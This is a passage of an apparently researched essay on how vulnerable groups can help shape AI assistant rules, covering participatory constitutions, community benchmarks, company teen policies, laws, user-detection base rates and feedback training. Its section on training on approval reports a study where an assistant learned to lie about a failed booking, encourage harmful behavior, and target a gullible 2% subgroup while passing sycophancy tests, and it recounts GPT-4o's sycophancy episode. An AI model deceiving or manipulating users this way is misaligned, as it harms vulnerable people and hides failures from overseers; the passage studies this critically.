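The developers mostly wrote about what an assistant must avoid, while the participants asked more often for fair answers that did not presume too much. The share of rules on a topic is a weak measure of priorities, though. A developer may need many rules about harm because there are many kinds of it. The researchers' choice of conversations also influenced the result, since people who read chatbots' answers about race and the wage gap will naturally talk about bias. Participants may also care about privacy even if there is no rule about it.

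Bergman and colleagues acknowledge that participants did not propose rules themselves or have to reach agreement. The project also did not test whether a model that followed the rules would do less harm.

In *CALMA*, Soni, Raman and Hadfield-Menell (2025) gave participants more control over what they discussed. They recruited 11 students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and 15 professionals from India to help define good behavior for a high-school history AI tutor. Participants learned the method through examples from an unrelated subject, so that the examples would not suggest answers. They then held their own conversations with the tutor, labeled what they noticed in its replies and grouped the labels. Finally, they met to agree on which qualities mattered and how to define them.

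The MIT students labeled the same answer about Thanksgiving "factual", "dry", "incomplete" and "racially biased". Both groups complained of bias, but the Indian participants mostly meant religious and colonial bias, while the students were more concerned with race and culture. A developer that only counted the word "bias" would have missed this difference.

The students settled on six qualities and the Indian group on eleven. Both lists included empathy and adjusting the complexity of answers. But agreeing on a quality is easier than agreeing on how much of it an assistant should have. For instance, autistic users might all agree that warmth matters in a chatbot but disagree about how much they want. A rule has to specify how warm the chatbot should be or let the user choose.

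The method also demands a lot from participants. Early labels included "summary" and "introduction", which describe the parts of an answer rather than what is good or bad about it. The labels improved only after the researchers changed the training. Soni and colleagues didn't choose the groups to represent anyone, and they didn't train a model on the results.

### Putting principles to a vote

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes an Anthropic experiment that used proposals from the American public to train a model. The researchers recruited 1,002 adults and excluded people unfamiliar with generative AI. Participants submitted 1,127 short statements about how an AI should behave and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense and requests that training could not fulfill, which left 275 statements.

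To choose among them, the researchers used software that sorted participants into two opinion groups according to their votes. Each statement's score was

score = (share of group 1 that agrees) × (share of group 2 that agrees)

A statement needed a score of about 0.723 to be included. If 95% of one group agreed with it, about 76% of the other group had to agree too. This prevented the larger group from outvoting the smaller one.

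But it protects a minority only if the software identifies that minority as a group. Suppose disabled people make up 5% of each opinion group, and all of them reject a statement that everyone else accepts. The score is 0.95 × 0.95, or 0.90, so the statement easily passes. If disabled people formed a third group with 10% agreement, the score would be 0.10 and the statement would fail. The method also makes it hard for a small group to add a rule. Even if every disabled participant supported one, about 84% of the others would have to agree. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* similarly criticizes the process as a kind of majority rule.

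One rule about disability did pass. It favors answers that show understanding toward disabled people, are accessible to them and adapt to their needs. Anthropic's own list at the time had no specific focus on accessibility.

Huang and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their list of principles. The model with the public's list showed less bias in all nine categories of a multiple-choice test that checks whether a model relies on stereotypes when a question leaves out information. The improvement was comparatively large for disability. The models did about equally well in math and language.

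The result fits the disability rule, but the two lists shared only about half of their ideas, so other differences between them could also explain it. A multiple-choice test would miss the patronizing answer to the Deaf student. Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of whether the model followed its principles.

A single rule can also have little influence within a long list. Constitutional AI normally picks one principle at random for each comparison, so each of 75 principles would be used in about 1.3% of comparisons. If 1% of the training questions mentioned a disability, the disability rule would be applied to a relevant question about once in 7,500 comparisons. A developer could avoid this by writing questions for each rule and always applying that rule to them. Huang and colleagues used the same questions for both models and later suggested that tailored questions might have worked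 better.

The Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that helped run the experiment, later let small communities vote on their own lists of rules. An existing model drafts an answer, checks it against the community's rules and revises it before the user sees it, so the community doesn't need to train a model. The nonprofit's *Community Models* describes three of these communities: Sri Lankan journalists, Nigerian influencers and people returning to society after long prison sentences.

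The former prisoners' rules cover risks a developer might never think of. Therapists who work for parole departments can pass on what a client tells them, so the usual advice to talk to a therapist or a parole officer can put someone at risk. The group wanted the assistant to recommend contacting a lawyer before a parole officer. Few people in a survey of the general public would know why this mattered.

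All three communities finished their rules, but members often made little use of the resulting chatbots. The Collective Intelligence Project concludes that community rules are more useful for systems people can't adjust themselves, such as a school's tutoring software, because users of a personal chatbot can ask for what they want. That may be true of a journalist who wants local examples, but a person losing touch with reality is unlikely to ask a chatbot to question his suspicions. The low use may also mean people don't want a separate chatbot, which would be a reason to put the rules into the assistants they already have.

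Communities can leave the final rules to experts. *Chain of Alignment* (2024) proposes that the public set the goals and experts work out which rules would achieve them. For answers about self-harm, people who have experienced it might say that they want to feel heard before they receive advice, and clinicians could specify when an injury makes it dangerous to wait.

Another proposal is to skip rules and train on stories that community members write. A Deaf woman might write about a student who asks an assistant about careers, and include both the answer that disappointed him and the one he needed. The model would learn to predict the words of many such stories before fine-tuning. In experiments, training on stories about well-behaved AI, mostly written by language models, has reduced models' bad behavior later, although results with the largest models are mixed. Stories preserve details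 that a one-line rule loses, but it's harder to inspect what a model learned from them. Nobody has shown that stories from a vulnerable group improve the answers its members receive.

### Tests built with communities

A group that had no part in training a model can still use a test to check it. For *DisaBench*, a team at Microsoft held five workshops with more than 100 disabled people, recruited through a network of disabled employees. Participants described harms they had encountered when using AI. In later working sessions, disabled contributors could in effect veto any category of harm they didn't recognize as meaningful.

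The team chose twelve categories, including dangerous advice, stereotyping, pity and erasure, which means ignoring a disability when it is relevant. It wrote 175 prompts: 81 ordinary questions and 94 attempts to provoke a bad answer. It gave the prompts to three models, Llama 4 Maverick, Grok-3 and Phi-4, and collected 525 answers. Two of four annotators with experience of disability judged each answer without knowing which model had produced it.

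They disagreed about 143 answers, or 27%. Their agreement beyond chance was only 0.09 out of 1 for pity and 0.18 for erasure, though these scores are imprecise because they come from only 33 and 30 answers. They agreed most on physical harm and stereotyping. If a blind person asks how to cook an egg and the assistant suggests touching the hot pan, the danger is obvious. Praise for a disabled person's courage is harder to judge, as it was for the disabled people in India and the United States who rated similar remarks.

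Kim, Tanase and Mallon had a fifth person settle the disputed cases. This person was an expert in provoking AI failures but had no personal experience of disability, and noticed fewer subtle harms than annotators whose own experience matched the subject. The fifth person labeled 57 of the disputed answers harmful, which brought the overall harm rate to 23.6%. Counting only the answers that both annotators had called harmful would have given 12.8%, and counting every disputed answer as well would have given 40%. The person who breaks ties therefore has a large influence on the result of a test like this.

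For contested categories such as pity, a developer could report how many disabled judges objected to each answer, and keep firm rules for clearer cases such as dangerous advice.

Even ordinary questions led to answers that the annotators collectively judged harmful about one time in seven. Two automated filters for abusive language caught only 1% and 2% of these answers. A developer relying on such filters could easily conclude that harmful answers were very rare.

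The annotators included the researchers who had designed the categories, so they may have agreed more with one another than outsiders would. No one on the team had direct experience of being Deaf or hard of hearing, and the team relied on workshop participants and published research for that perspective.

In India, the Samiksha project built a test for health chatbots with civil-society organizations and paid data workers. Hamna, Bhat and colleagues (2026), in *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up*, interviewed five organizations that work on health, most of which already ran chatbots. The organizations explained what people ask about and what a good answer should do. Fifteen data workers then wrote 810 questions in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam. One question was whether wearing jeans at night makes it harder for women to have children. Another was what to do when older women at home say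 that a baby should breastfeed right after birth but hospital doctors prevent it.

The organizations sometimes wanted opposite things. One favored reassuring answers, even slightly optimistic ones, while another wanted complete facts with references. Hamna and colleagues combined the organizations' advice into four criteria: clarity, helpfulness, accuracy and completeness. Twenty-three workers used these criteria to score answers from three models.

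Two language models scored the same answers. Their scores had a correlation of about 0.40 with each other but only 0.13 with the workers' scores (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). The AI judges gave nearly everything high marks and often overlooked missing information and awkward language. Part of the gap may come from noise in the workers' ratings, and scores bunched near the top also lower a correlation. The result still raises a concern for Constitutional AI, in which a model decides whether an answer fits a rule. Even if a community writes a good rule, the AI judge may not apply it as the community would.

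All but one of the workers who wrote questions had been to university, none was older than 36, and all used chatbots regularly. They could contribute knowledge of local language and family life, but they may not have known the concerns of the poor and rural patients some of the organizations serve. They found accuracy hard to judge, so a health test also needs medical experts.

### What companies write for vulnerable users

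*Our approach to the Model Spec* describes OpenAI's published behavior policy, the Model Spec, as a shared framework for training and evaluation. *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) describes principles that OpenAI added in December 2025 for users aged 13 to 17. These principles put safety ahead of other goals and direct teenagers toward offline support. ChatGPT is also supposed to take extra care with topics such as self-harm, eating disorders and requests to keep unsafe behavior secret. The last topic is relevant to the 16-year-old who has told nobody that she hurts herself.

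The rules became stricter in August 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) says that ChatGPT should not use romantic language with teenagers, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings. The chatbot that promised a student it would always listen would probably break this rule, although most children preferred it to the plainer one. OpenAI may have good reason to overrule such a preference. It cites developmental science and expert guidance, but doesn't say whether it asked teenagers about the rule.

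In *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, written for the advocacy group Common Sense Media, Torney and Radesky point out that teenagers can still make ChatGPT's style warmer and more enthusiastic, which may encourage attachment whatever the chatbot says about its feelings. Common Sense Media had not yet tested the new version.

OpenAI's tests for under-18s may not cover emotional dependence. The company had earlier added emotional reliance to its standard safety tests, according to a report quoted in *AI Craziness Mitigation Efforts*. But when it announced new tests for under-18s, the examples it gave were self-harm, eating disorders, violence, sexual content and age-restricted products. Rules also fail in practice. In *Helping people when they need it most*, OpenAI admitted that its filters had sometimes rated messages as less serious than they were and let through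 content they should have blocked.

Anthropic's main rule about minors excludes them from Claude.ai, whose users must be at least 18. Anthropic writes in *Protecting the well-being of our users* that Claude should respond with compassion to adults who mention suicide or self-harm and point them toward human support. A separate model scans conversations and displays a banner with crisis services when it detects a possible risk. Businesses that build crisis-support products on Claude must also provide a way to reach such services, according to a clause quoted in ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Usage Policy*.

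Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in 86% of longer test conversations about suicide and self-harm, compared with 56% for an earlier model. In training, Anthropic decides what counts as appropriate using people's feedback and its own ideas about Claude's character, with advice from in-house experts. It does not say that people who have been suicidal set the standard for the test. The 86% may therefore measure how well Claude meets Anthropic's expectations rather than how helpful such people would find it.

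Both companies have consulted outsiders, but they give little detail about the results.

| Who was consulted | OpenAI | Anthropic | What the input changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians and researchers | The American Psychological Association reviewed an early draft of the teen principles; more than 260 mental health experts advise on ChatGPT | In-house experts; clinicians and researchers convened by a suicide prevention association | General influence, but no specific rule |
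| Advocates and support services | Common Sense Media and everyone.ai helped with teen safety policies for outside developers | ThroughLine, a helpline network, advised on crisis responses | Helpline listings at both companies; no specific behavior rule |
| General public | A survey of more than 1,000 people worldwide | The vote by 1,002 Americans | OpenAI adopted some changes; Anthropic adopted one principle in later models |
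| People with lived experience | Youth representatives attended a meeting in 2026, and OpenAI plans to hear from more teenagers and families | People who have had thoughts of suicide or self-harm, through the same association | None described |

The clearest record of a group's judgments becoming written rules concerns the general public. In *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI compared survey answers with the Model Spec and turned disagreements into proposed changes. It adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. Nothing comparable exists for vulnerable groups. OpenAI says the psychologists who saw its draft offered "important insights for the long term", but it doesn't say which sentences they changed. Anthropic's published protocol on suicide and self-harm mentions "various external partners" without naming most of them.

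OpenAI seems to have consulted teenagers late. The meeting with youth representatives came after the company published its teen principles, and participants discussed gaps in support rather than the wording of the rules. In *Working with the American Psychological Association on youth mental health and AI* (2026), OpenAI calls it essential to base its work on lived experience, and describes most of that listening as still to come.

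One person can have both professional and personal knowledge. Psychiatric Times (2025) asked Ursula Whiteside, a clinical psychologist who has had suicidal thoughts herself, how ChatGPT could better help suicidal people. Someone like her can connect how an answer feels with what research shows. But she may not speak for a teenager who has always avoided professionals.

Companies could show what participation achieved by publishing the draft of a rule, the objections to it and the final wording, much as OpenAI did with its public survey. They could do so without naming any participant.

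### Where the law has already decided

State laws now set some rules that companies used to choose for themselves. California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. It covers chatbots that can meet a person's social needs over repeated conversations, and it requires their operators to have a protocol for users who express thoughts of suicide or self-harm. The protocol must include a referral to crisis services, and operators must publish its details. When an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also remind the user at least every three hours that the chatbot isn't human and that they should take a break. New York has required crisis referrals from AI companions since November 2025.

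CDO Magazine reported that 42 US state attorneys general jointly urged technology companies to strengthen protections for children and vulnerable users. In *A European Youth Safety Blueprint for AI Chatbots*, OpenAI also asks European policymakers to require safety policies for under-18s.

These laws limit what a group can decide. If a panel of people who have self-harmed concluded that an assistant should never mention a crisis line, a company covered by the California law couldn't follow that advice. But the law doesn't specify how an assistant should speak to the 16-year-old, whether it should first ask if she is injured, or what it should say if she has called a hotline before and doesn't want to call again.

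## How would an assistant know when a group's preferences apply?

A developer may have a good rule for answering a Deaf student's question about careers, or may have trained an assistant to answer one group differently from everyone else. Either approach helps only if the assistant applies it in the right conversations. Developers can arrange this in four ways.

| Route | How it works | Who misses out | What the company learns |
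|---|---|---|---|
| The user says so | The user mentions a condition, and the assistant adapts | People who have no diagnosis, fear stigma or don't think they are ill | A named condition, which may stay in the assistant's memory |
| The user chooses a setting | A menu or slider changes the style or the amount of caution | People who never open the menu or don't know what to ask for | A preference that many other users share |
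| The system infers it | A model estimates membership from conversations and account activity | Members who don't behave like the typical member | A guess about every user, including those who would never have told |
| Everyone gets the change | The developer changes the default | Users who want the opposite | Nothing |

### What happens when a user mentions autism

The first route needs no new technology, because language models already adapt their answers to what people say about themselves. Wohn, Çarık and colleagues (2026), in *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?*, tested how models do this for autistic users. They took 12 stereotypes about autistic people from earlier research, such as introversion, obsessiveness and a lack of interest in romance, and wrote a dilemma with two reasonable options for each. In the dilemma about introversion, a tired worker asks whether to join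 colleagues for drinks or go home and rest.

Six language models each wrote 20 variations of every dilemma, for a total of 120 per stereotype. The same models then had to choose one of the two options. The user in each prompt disclosed nothing, disclosed autism, claimed the stereotyped trait or claimed its opposite. With ten runs per condition, the models gave about 345,000 answers.

The prompts about traits tested whether a stereotype could explain a change in advice. If telling a model you are shy doesn't change its advice about a party, a change after "I am autistic" is unlikely to come from the stereotype that autistic people are shy. Claiming a trait rather than its opposite changed the advice in 64 of the 72 combinations of model and stereotype, while disclosing autism changed it in 36 of them.

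Advice about social invitations changed the most. The table shows how often each model told the user to decline.

| Model | Nothing disclosed | User claims to be introverted, shy or similar | User discloses autism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 16% | 56% | 74% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 34% | 41% | 61% |
| GPT-4o mini | 37% | 54% | 77% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 40% | 50% | 84% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 40% | 74% | 74% |
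| Qwen3 235B | 44% | 55% | 75% |

Across all six models, the share rose from 35% to 74% when the user said they were autistic, but only to 55% when the user said they were introverted. The models therefore treated autism as a stronger reason to stay home than introversion itself.

Disclosure also made the models recommend familiar options more often. Llama 4 Scout recommended sticking with a favorite, such as a film the user had already seen ten times, in 24% of cases without disclosure and 79% with it. Five of the six models became less likely to recommend going on a date. Answers to questions about honesty and intelligence hardly changed.

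Stereotypes don't explain all of this. Wohn and colleagues used dilemmas about confronting someone to test the stereotype that autistic people are dangerous. DeepSeek-V3 recommended confrontation to 69% of users who called themselves dangerous or violent and 62% of those who called themselves calm or safe, so applying the stereotype should raise the share for users who disclose autism. Disclosure instead lowered it from 67% to 57%. A general tendency to recommend caution to anyone who mentions a disability would fit that result better.

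The percentages probably overstate what users would notice, because people seldom ask an assistant to choose between A and B, and an open-ended answer could suggest going but leaving after an hour. All six models are from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones may behave differently. A change in advice isn't necessarily wrong, since people who mention autism usually expect it to affect the answer.

### What autistic people thought of the advice

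Wohn and colleagues showed some of these results to 11 autistic adults in the United States, along with pairs of answers written with and without disclosure of autism. Several liked the answers written with disclosure because they were more specific and gave them definite things to do. One described the answers without disclosure as "word vomit". Another appreciated the caution because she did not want an assistant to push her into burnout.

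Other participants objected to the same caution. One was furious that a model had discouraged a user from asking someone out and thought such advice could do real damage. Another said of the advice to hold back and blend in, "It's keeping you safe. It's not helping you be you." Some found the tone cold or thought it treated autistic people as broken. The same person sometimes welcomed cautious advice in one situation and found it patronizing in another.

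The models' explanations softened some of these judgments. One participant had assumed from a chart that the reasoning was condescending, then read an explanation that cited concern for the user's comfort. The explanation may have been good, or it may have made a stereotype easier to accept. A user who receives a single answer with a sensible reason can't see that the model would have told most other people to go to the party.

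An assistant can therefore respond to disclosure by applying a stereotype instead of following the user's preferences. The word "autistic" shifted the advice in one direction, although the interviewees disagreed about whether they wanted that. Training on autistic people's own choices might correct this, but Wohn and colleagues note that nobody has a large dataset of how autistic and non-autistic people judge AI answers.

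Most interviewees would still disclose autism when asking for personal advice, but several preferred to describe relevant traits or needs instead of giving a label. A user might write, "Loud bars exhaust me, but I want to know my team better." The assistant then knows the user's problem and goal, neither of which it could infer from a diagnosis.

The effects of a disclosure can also last longer than the user intends. ChatGPT saves some facts about users as "memories" that influence later conversations. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Das and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,050 memories donated by 80 regular users. ChatGPT had created 96% of the memories without an explicit request. It had saved health information about 35% of the users, although OpenAI says it trains the system not to store such details unless users ask. The 35% is approximate because GPT-4o sorted the memories, and its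 labels matched human annotators' only 74% of the time on average. Still, someone who mentions autism once, in a question about noisy offices, could receive more cautious dating advice months later.

Many people will never tell an assistant that they belong to a vulnerable group. A man who is becoming psychotic may not think he is ill, and a 16-year-old who hides her self-harm from everyone may hide it from a chatbot too.

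### Choosing a setting

Several interviewees wanted a menu where they could enter their traits and goals themselves. One suggested switching between answers for autistic and non-autistic people. Wohn and colleagues also propose a slider between comfort and challenge that would adjust the model's internal signals. A tired worker who wanted encouragement to go out could move the slider toward challenge without mentioning autism.

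A setting named after a behavior reveals much less about a user's health than one named after a condition. In the earlier example, 355 of every 1,000 users wanted a plain style, and 12 of those 355 were autistic. A person who turned it on would have a 3.4% chance of being autistic, compared with 2% for users in general, so the company would learn almost nothing about that person's health. A record of who turned on an "autism mode" would be a list of people who probably have the condition.

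The drawback is that users have to choose the settings themselves. Wohn and colleagues warn that people asking for help may not know what kind of support they need. More detailed settings can fit a person better, but they take longer to fill in, and someone in distress is unlikely to look for them. A developer can reduce the effort by offering the choice in the conversation, for example by asking whether the user wants reassurance or a push.

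### Inference and the base-rate problem

Language models already guess things about their users without being asked. Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, ran 14,000 simulated conversations with three small models and used simple classifiers to read the models' internal representations of the user. When simulated users mentioned hobbies, foods or character traits stereotypically linked to a group, the models tended to assign them to that group, especially for gender and race. Sometimes this overrode what the user had said, so a simulated user who introduced himself as a man and then talked about designing clothes could be represented as a woman. The experiment did not cover disability, but it shows that stating an identity doesn't necessarily stop a model from guessing another.

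A developer could also build a detector on purpose. Suppose 2% of users belong to a group, and the detector catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 5% of everyone else. Among 10,000 users, it would flag 180 of the 200 members and 490 of the 9,800 others. The chance that a flagged user belongs to the group is

(0.90 × 0.02) / (0.90 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.98) = 27%

Nearly three quarters of the users the detector flags would be outside the group, even though it seems accurate. This is because the group's base rate, its share of all users, is low, so even a low error rate among everyone else can produce more false alarms than correct flags.

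A stricter detector raises fewer false alarms but misses more members. If it caught 60% of the group and wrongly flagged 1% of others, 55% of flagged users would be members, but it would miss 80 of the 200 members. Educated Guesswork's *Understanding age assurance accuracy*, a blog post on similar errors in age checks, explains that moving the threshold can't reduce both kinds of error at once. Some errors also recur, so checking again wouldn't correct them. For example, a novelist who writes in the voice of a paranoid narrator might trigger a psychosis detector every week.

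Using the detector only on subjects where it matters could help more. In an earlier example, a group sent 40% of the messages about feeling watched or talked about. With the same error rates, 92% of flagged messages on that subject would come from members. In practice there would probably be more false alarms, because other people who write about feeling watched are harder to tell apart from the group.

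Whether 27% is good enough depends on what the assistant does with the flag. The first detector flags about 2.7 outsiders for every member, so acting on its flags is worthwhile if the benefit to a member is more than 2.7 times the harm to an outsider. A gentler default can easily meet that standard. For example, if the assistant answers the question and also asks how the user has been sleeping, each of the 490 outsiders loses a few seconds.

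Withholding information is much harder to justify. Suppose the detector looks for suicide risk, and the assistant won't tell flagged users the maximum safe dose of a common painkiller. Most of the people it refuses would be outsiders with an ordinary reason to ask, and one of them might take too much because she didn't get an answer. Many of the 180 members would have an ordinary reason too. A user flagged by mistake also can't correct the label, because the refusal doesn't reveal that a label caused it.

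Even a gentle response doesn't remove the privacy risk. The detector has to examine all 10,000 users, and if the company keeps the results, it has a list of 670 people with suspected health conditions, 490 of them wrongly labeled. A leak could harm people on the list whether or not their label was correct.

### Age prediction in ChatGPT

ChatGPT already infers which users are teenagers. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* describes a model that considers how long an account has existed, when it is active, how its use changes over time and what age its owner stated. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* lists the general topics of conversation as another signal. If the system estimates that someone is under 18, it turns on ChatGPT for Teens, even if the person gave an adult date of birth. The teen version is a collection of settings, instructions and filters rather than a separate model.

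If the system moves an adult into the teen version, they keep their account and receive an email and a prompt to verify their age. Persona, an outside company, asks for a live selfie, a government ID or both, depending on the country. According to OpenAI, Persona deletes the images within seven days and passes on only a date of birth or an age estimate. A successful check removes the teen protections and stops further age prediction. Other users may not have this option, because verification isn't available for every account.

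OpenAI calls the system "not perfect" but gives no error rate. According to a Wall Street Journal report cited by The Decoder, it at times classed about 12% of minors as adults. With roughly 100 million users under 18 each week, that would be 12 million young people. New York has proposed limits on such errors under a social media law. Educated Guesswork lists the limits by age, from 1% for 13-year-olds to 15% for 17-year-olds. With equal numbers of users at each age from 13 to 17, the limits would average 5.6%, less than half the reported rate.

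No comparable figure exists for adults whom the system mistakes for teenagers. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults who were annoyed at being placed in the teen version and saw the check as an invasion of privacy. YouTube's age prediction has also misclassified many adults, according to Android Authority's *ChatGPT is rolling out YouTube-style age prediction* (2026), which gives no rate either. If a tenth of ChatGPT's users are under 18 and the system wrongly flagged 5% of adults, about two thirds of flagged users would be minors. That share is far higher than 27%, mainly because teenagers are a larger group.

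In October 2026, the *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* from the Youth AI Safety Institute, Common Sense Media's research arm, reported that test accounts registered to adults never switched to the teen version, even after many days. When testers told ChatGPT that they were 13, it acknowledged this but the account did not change. OpenAI said the testing did not reflect how its safeguards work, according to Bot Mutiny's *Common Sense Rates ChatGPT for Teens an Unacceptable Risk* (2026). Test accounts may give the system less history to judge than a real teenager's account would. Even so, a child's plain statement of her age is better evidence than her login times, and a system that ignores it has a serious gap.

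Parental alerts showed a similar pattern. The Youth AI Safety Institute received no alerts from more than a dozen new accounts on which testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating. It received them only from accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations. If alerts depend on accumulated history, they could miss a teenager who first turns to ChatGPT during a crisis.

The appeal process also works better for some people than for others. Educated Guesswork estimates that about 9% of American adults have no valid driver's license, though some of them have another ID. Software that compares a selfie with a document can fail for people with facial differences, so some disabled adults could have trouble proving their age. Other traits are harder to prove than age, which most people can show with a document. People have no similar document showing that they are not at risk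 of psychosis, and few would send a company their medical records to get a fuller answer.

### Changing the default for everyone

The last route is to improve the assistant's answers for everyone, which requires neither detection nor disclosure. Accessible buildings show why this can work. Wheelchair users can use a ramp without disclosing a diagnosis, and the ramp also helps parents with strollers. Similarly, the autistic interviewees asked for direct advice with concrete steps, which many other people would presumably like too. Asking a tired worker what he hopes to get from the evening would help whether or not he is autistic, and the assistant wouldn't have to guess.

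A universal change reaches people who don't know they belong to a group, including the man who doesn't think he is ill, but it also affects everyone else. In the detector example, it would reach all 200 members and 9,800 outsiders, or 49 outsiders for each member. If the change is a nuisance to outsiders, the benefit to each member has to be more than 49 times the nuisance to each outsider for the change to be worthwhile. Not reinforcing a delusion might meet that standard, while a slightly plainer tone probably wouldn't. If outsiders like the change or don't notice it, the ratio doesn't matter.

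The analogy fails when people need opposite things. A building can have both a ramp and stairs, but its lobby can't be both bright enough for someone with low vision and dim enough for someone overwhelmed by bright light. Similarly, a single answer to a lonely teenager can't be both warm and plain, and the autistic interviewees disagreed with one another about caution. In such cases, the developer can choose the default that does the least harm when it is wrong and let users change it in the conversation without explaining why.

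## What if a group prefers behavior that harms it?

People may not want the least harmful default. A person who uses an assistant every night may ask for answers that make her condition worse and rate them highly. Whether a developer should follow her ratings depends on what they measure.

A person's immediate choice is the answer she picks or rewards at the time. Her considered preference is what she would want if she had good information and time to think, and her welfare is how well her life goes. For most requests these agree, since someone who asks for a train time wants the right one now, would want it on reflection, and is better off with it. They can conflict when an answer brings relief now and harm later, and preference data mostly records immediate choices.

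### The same question every night

Obsessive compulsive disorder (OCD) combines distressing, unwanted thoughts (obsessions) with repeated acts meant to relieve the distress (compulsions). A woman with OCD might feel a bump while driving home and fear she has hit a cyclist. She asks an assistant whether she could have done so without noticing. It tells her that this is very unlikely, and she feels better, but she asks again the next night.

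*Reassurance Robots* (Barkhuff, 2026) explains that reassurance often brings temporary relief but tends to make OCD worse over time. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each reassurance lowers a user's distress by 4 points that evening but raises it by half a point on each of the next ten evenings. After ten nights of asking, she starts each evening 5 points above her original level and ends it 1 point above. Asking still makes her feel better on any given evening, but she would be better off if she had never started. A thumbs-up given right after the answer reflects the 4 points of relief but not the later increase in distress.

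On reflection, she might prefer to stop. Barkhuff, who has personal experience of OCD, read 100 posts about AI from a Reddit forum on the condition. In 31 of them, people described using AI for compulsions, such as seeking reassurance, confessing or having it make their decisions. Many of these posters asked how to stop. One was taking questions to ChatGPT instead of to friends, and suspected the friends thought the problem had improved.

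But another poster wrote that reassurance from AI always helped to end a spiral of anxiety. That person's considered preference may be mistaken, or reassurance may harm them less than it harms others. People on such a forum have often learned the language of treatment, so they may be more likely than others with OCD to see reassurance as a problem. Barkhuff cites an estimate that up to 75% of American OCD cases are undiagnosed.

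Physical symptoms make the problem harder. *Can I Trust My Body?* (2026), a personal account of three years of using ChatGPT during panic attacks, notes that one conversation can move from explanation to reassurance to triage as the user adds information. A racing heart may be a symptom of another panic attack or of a heart problem, so an assistant that refused to discuss symptoms with anxious users could miss an emergency.

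### Training on approval

A developer could train an assistant directly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what might happen as a result. They started with a small version of Meta's Llama 3 that already had safety training, and used other language models to play the users and rate its answers. After each round, they trained the assistant toward the answers the simulated users liked and away from those they disliked.

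In one situation, a travel-booking tool failed where the user couldn't see it. Users gave bad ratings when the assistant admitted the error, so it learned to say the booking had succeeded. In therapy-like conversations, users wanted approval for something harmful, such as violence or drug use, and the assistant learned to encourage them. It also learned to agree with extreme political views and to play down risks when users were unsure whether to try something dangerous. Harmful behavior emerged within a few rounds.

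Williams and colleagues then made the therapy conversations more realistic by having only 2% of users reward harmful encouragement. The descriptions of these users implied that they were gullible or depended too much on the assistant. The assistant learned to encourage harmful behavior in these users while giving everyone else appropriate answers.

If 2% of users approve only of harmful encouragement and 98% approve only of sound advice, an assistant that always gives sound advice gets approval 98% of the time. One that can tell the two groups apart and gives each what it approves of gets approval every time. So the ability to adapt to a group, which could give people with psychosis a safer answer, could also give them a worse one.

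The assistant that targeted the 2% scored no worse than the original model on standard tests of sycophancy and toxic language. Adding ordinary safety data improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harm, even when that data made up three quarters of the training set. Having another model remove harmful examples before training worked better in some situations, but in the booking situation the assistant stopped lying and began steering users away from booking at all.

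The researchers used simulated users instead of real people and designed them to reward manipulation. The experiments show what such feedback can teach a model, but not how often real users give it. Williams and colleagues also point out that paid raters are harder to exploit individually, because the model usually knows nothing about the person who will judge its answer. A developer can keep this advantage of general raters when recruiting from a vulnerable group by asking members to judge other people's conversations instead of their own.

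### The GPT-4o episode

OpenAI ran into a related problem in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, made it flatter users, fuel their anger and urge them toward impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The company believed that this and other changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

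Before OpenAI launched the GPT‑4o update, its standard tests looked good and the small number of users who tried the update liked it, but some of the company's expert testers felt that something was slightly off. OpenAI went with the users' ratings, began withdrawing the update three days after finishing the rollout, and later called the launch a mistake. In an earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction.

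OpenAI had changed several things at once, so we can't tell from its account how much the clicks contributed. Employees who had spent a long time with the model noticed a fault that quick ratings had not revealed, but some users had a very different attachment to GPT-4o.

In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, and users protested under the hashtag #keep4o. The April update was long gone by then, so they were not defending it. OpenAI restored GPT-4o within days, then retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026 with about two weeks' notice.

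Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analyzed 1,482 English posts from nine days in August. About 27% expressed an attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% described relying on it for work or other practical tasks. One user credited it with saving them from anxiety and depression. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, followed the protest for eight months and collected 61,846 posts. Of the 22,879 that gave a reason for keeping the model, 37% mentioned trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship, 29% appealed to users' rights, and 28% said that nothing else was equivalent. GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of the model in dispute, sorted the posts, so these shares depend on how it classified them.

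*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) suggests reading the protest as grief caused by attachment rather than a rational assessment of what users had lost. It also cites a researcher who considered such attachment a safety concern because it leads users to oppose a model's removal. That view is hard to disprove, because if objecting to the removal is a symptom of attachment, no user can ever give a good reason for keeping the model. People who argue in public for months also seem to have more than an immediate preference.

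An attachment can be bad for someone even if they have thought it through, and neither Lai nor Wu measured whether the protesters were better off with GPT-4o. Both samples also leave out people who used the model but never posted, and Lai's posts came from only 381 accounts.

### Do raters reward agreement?

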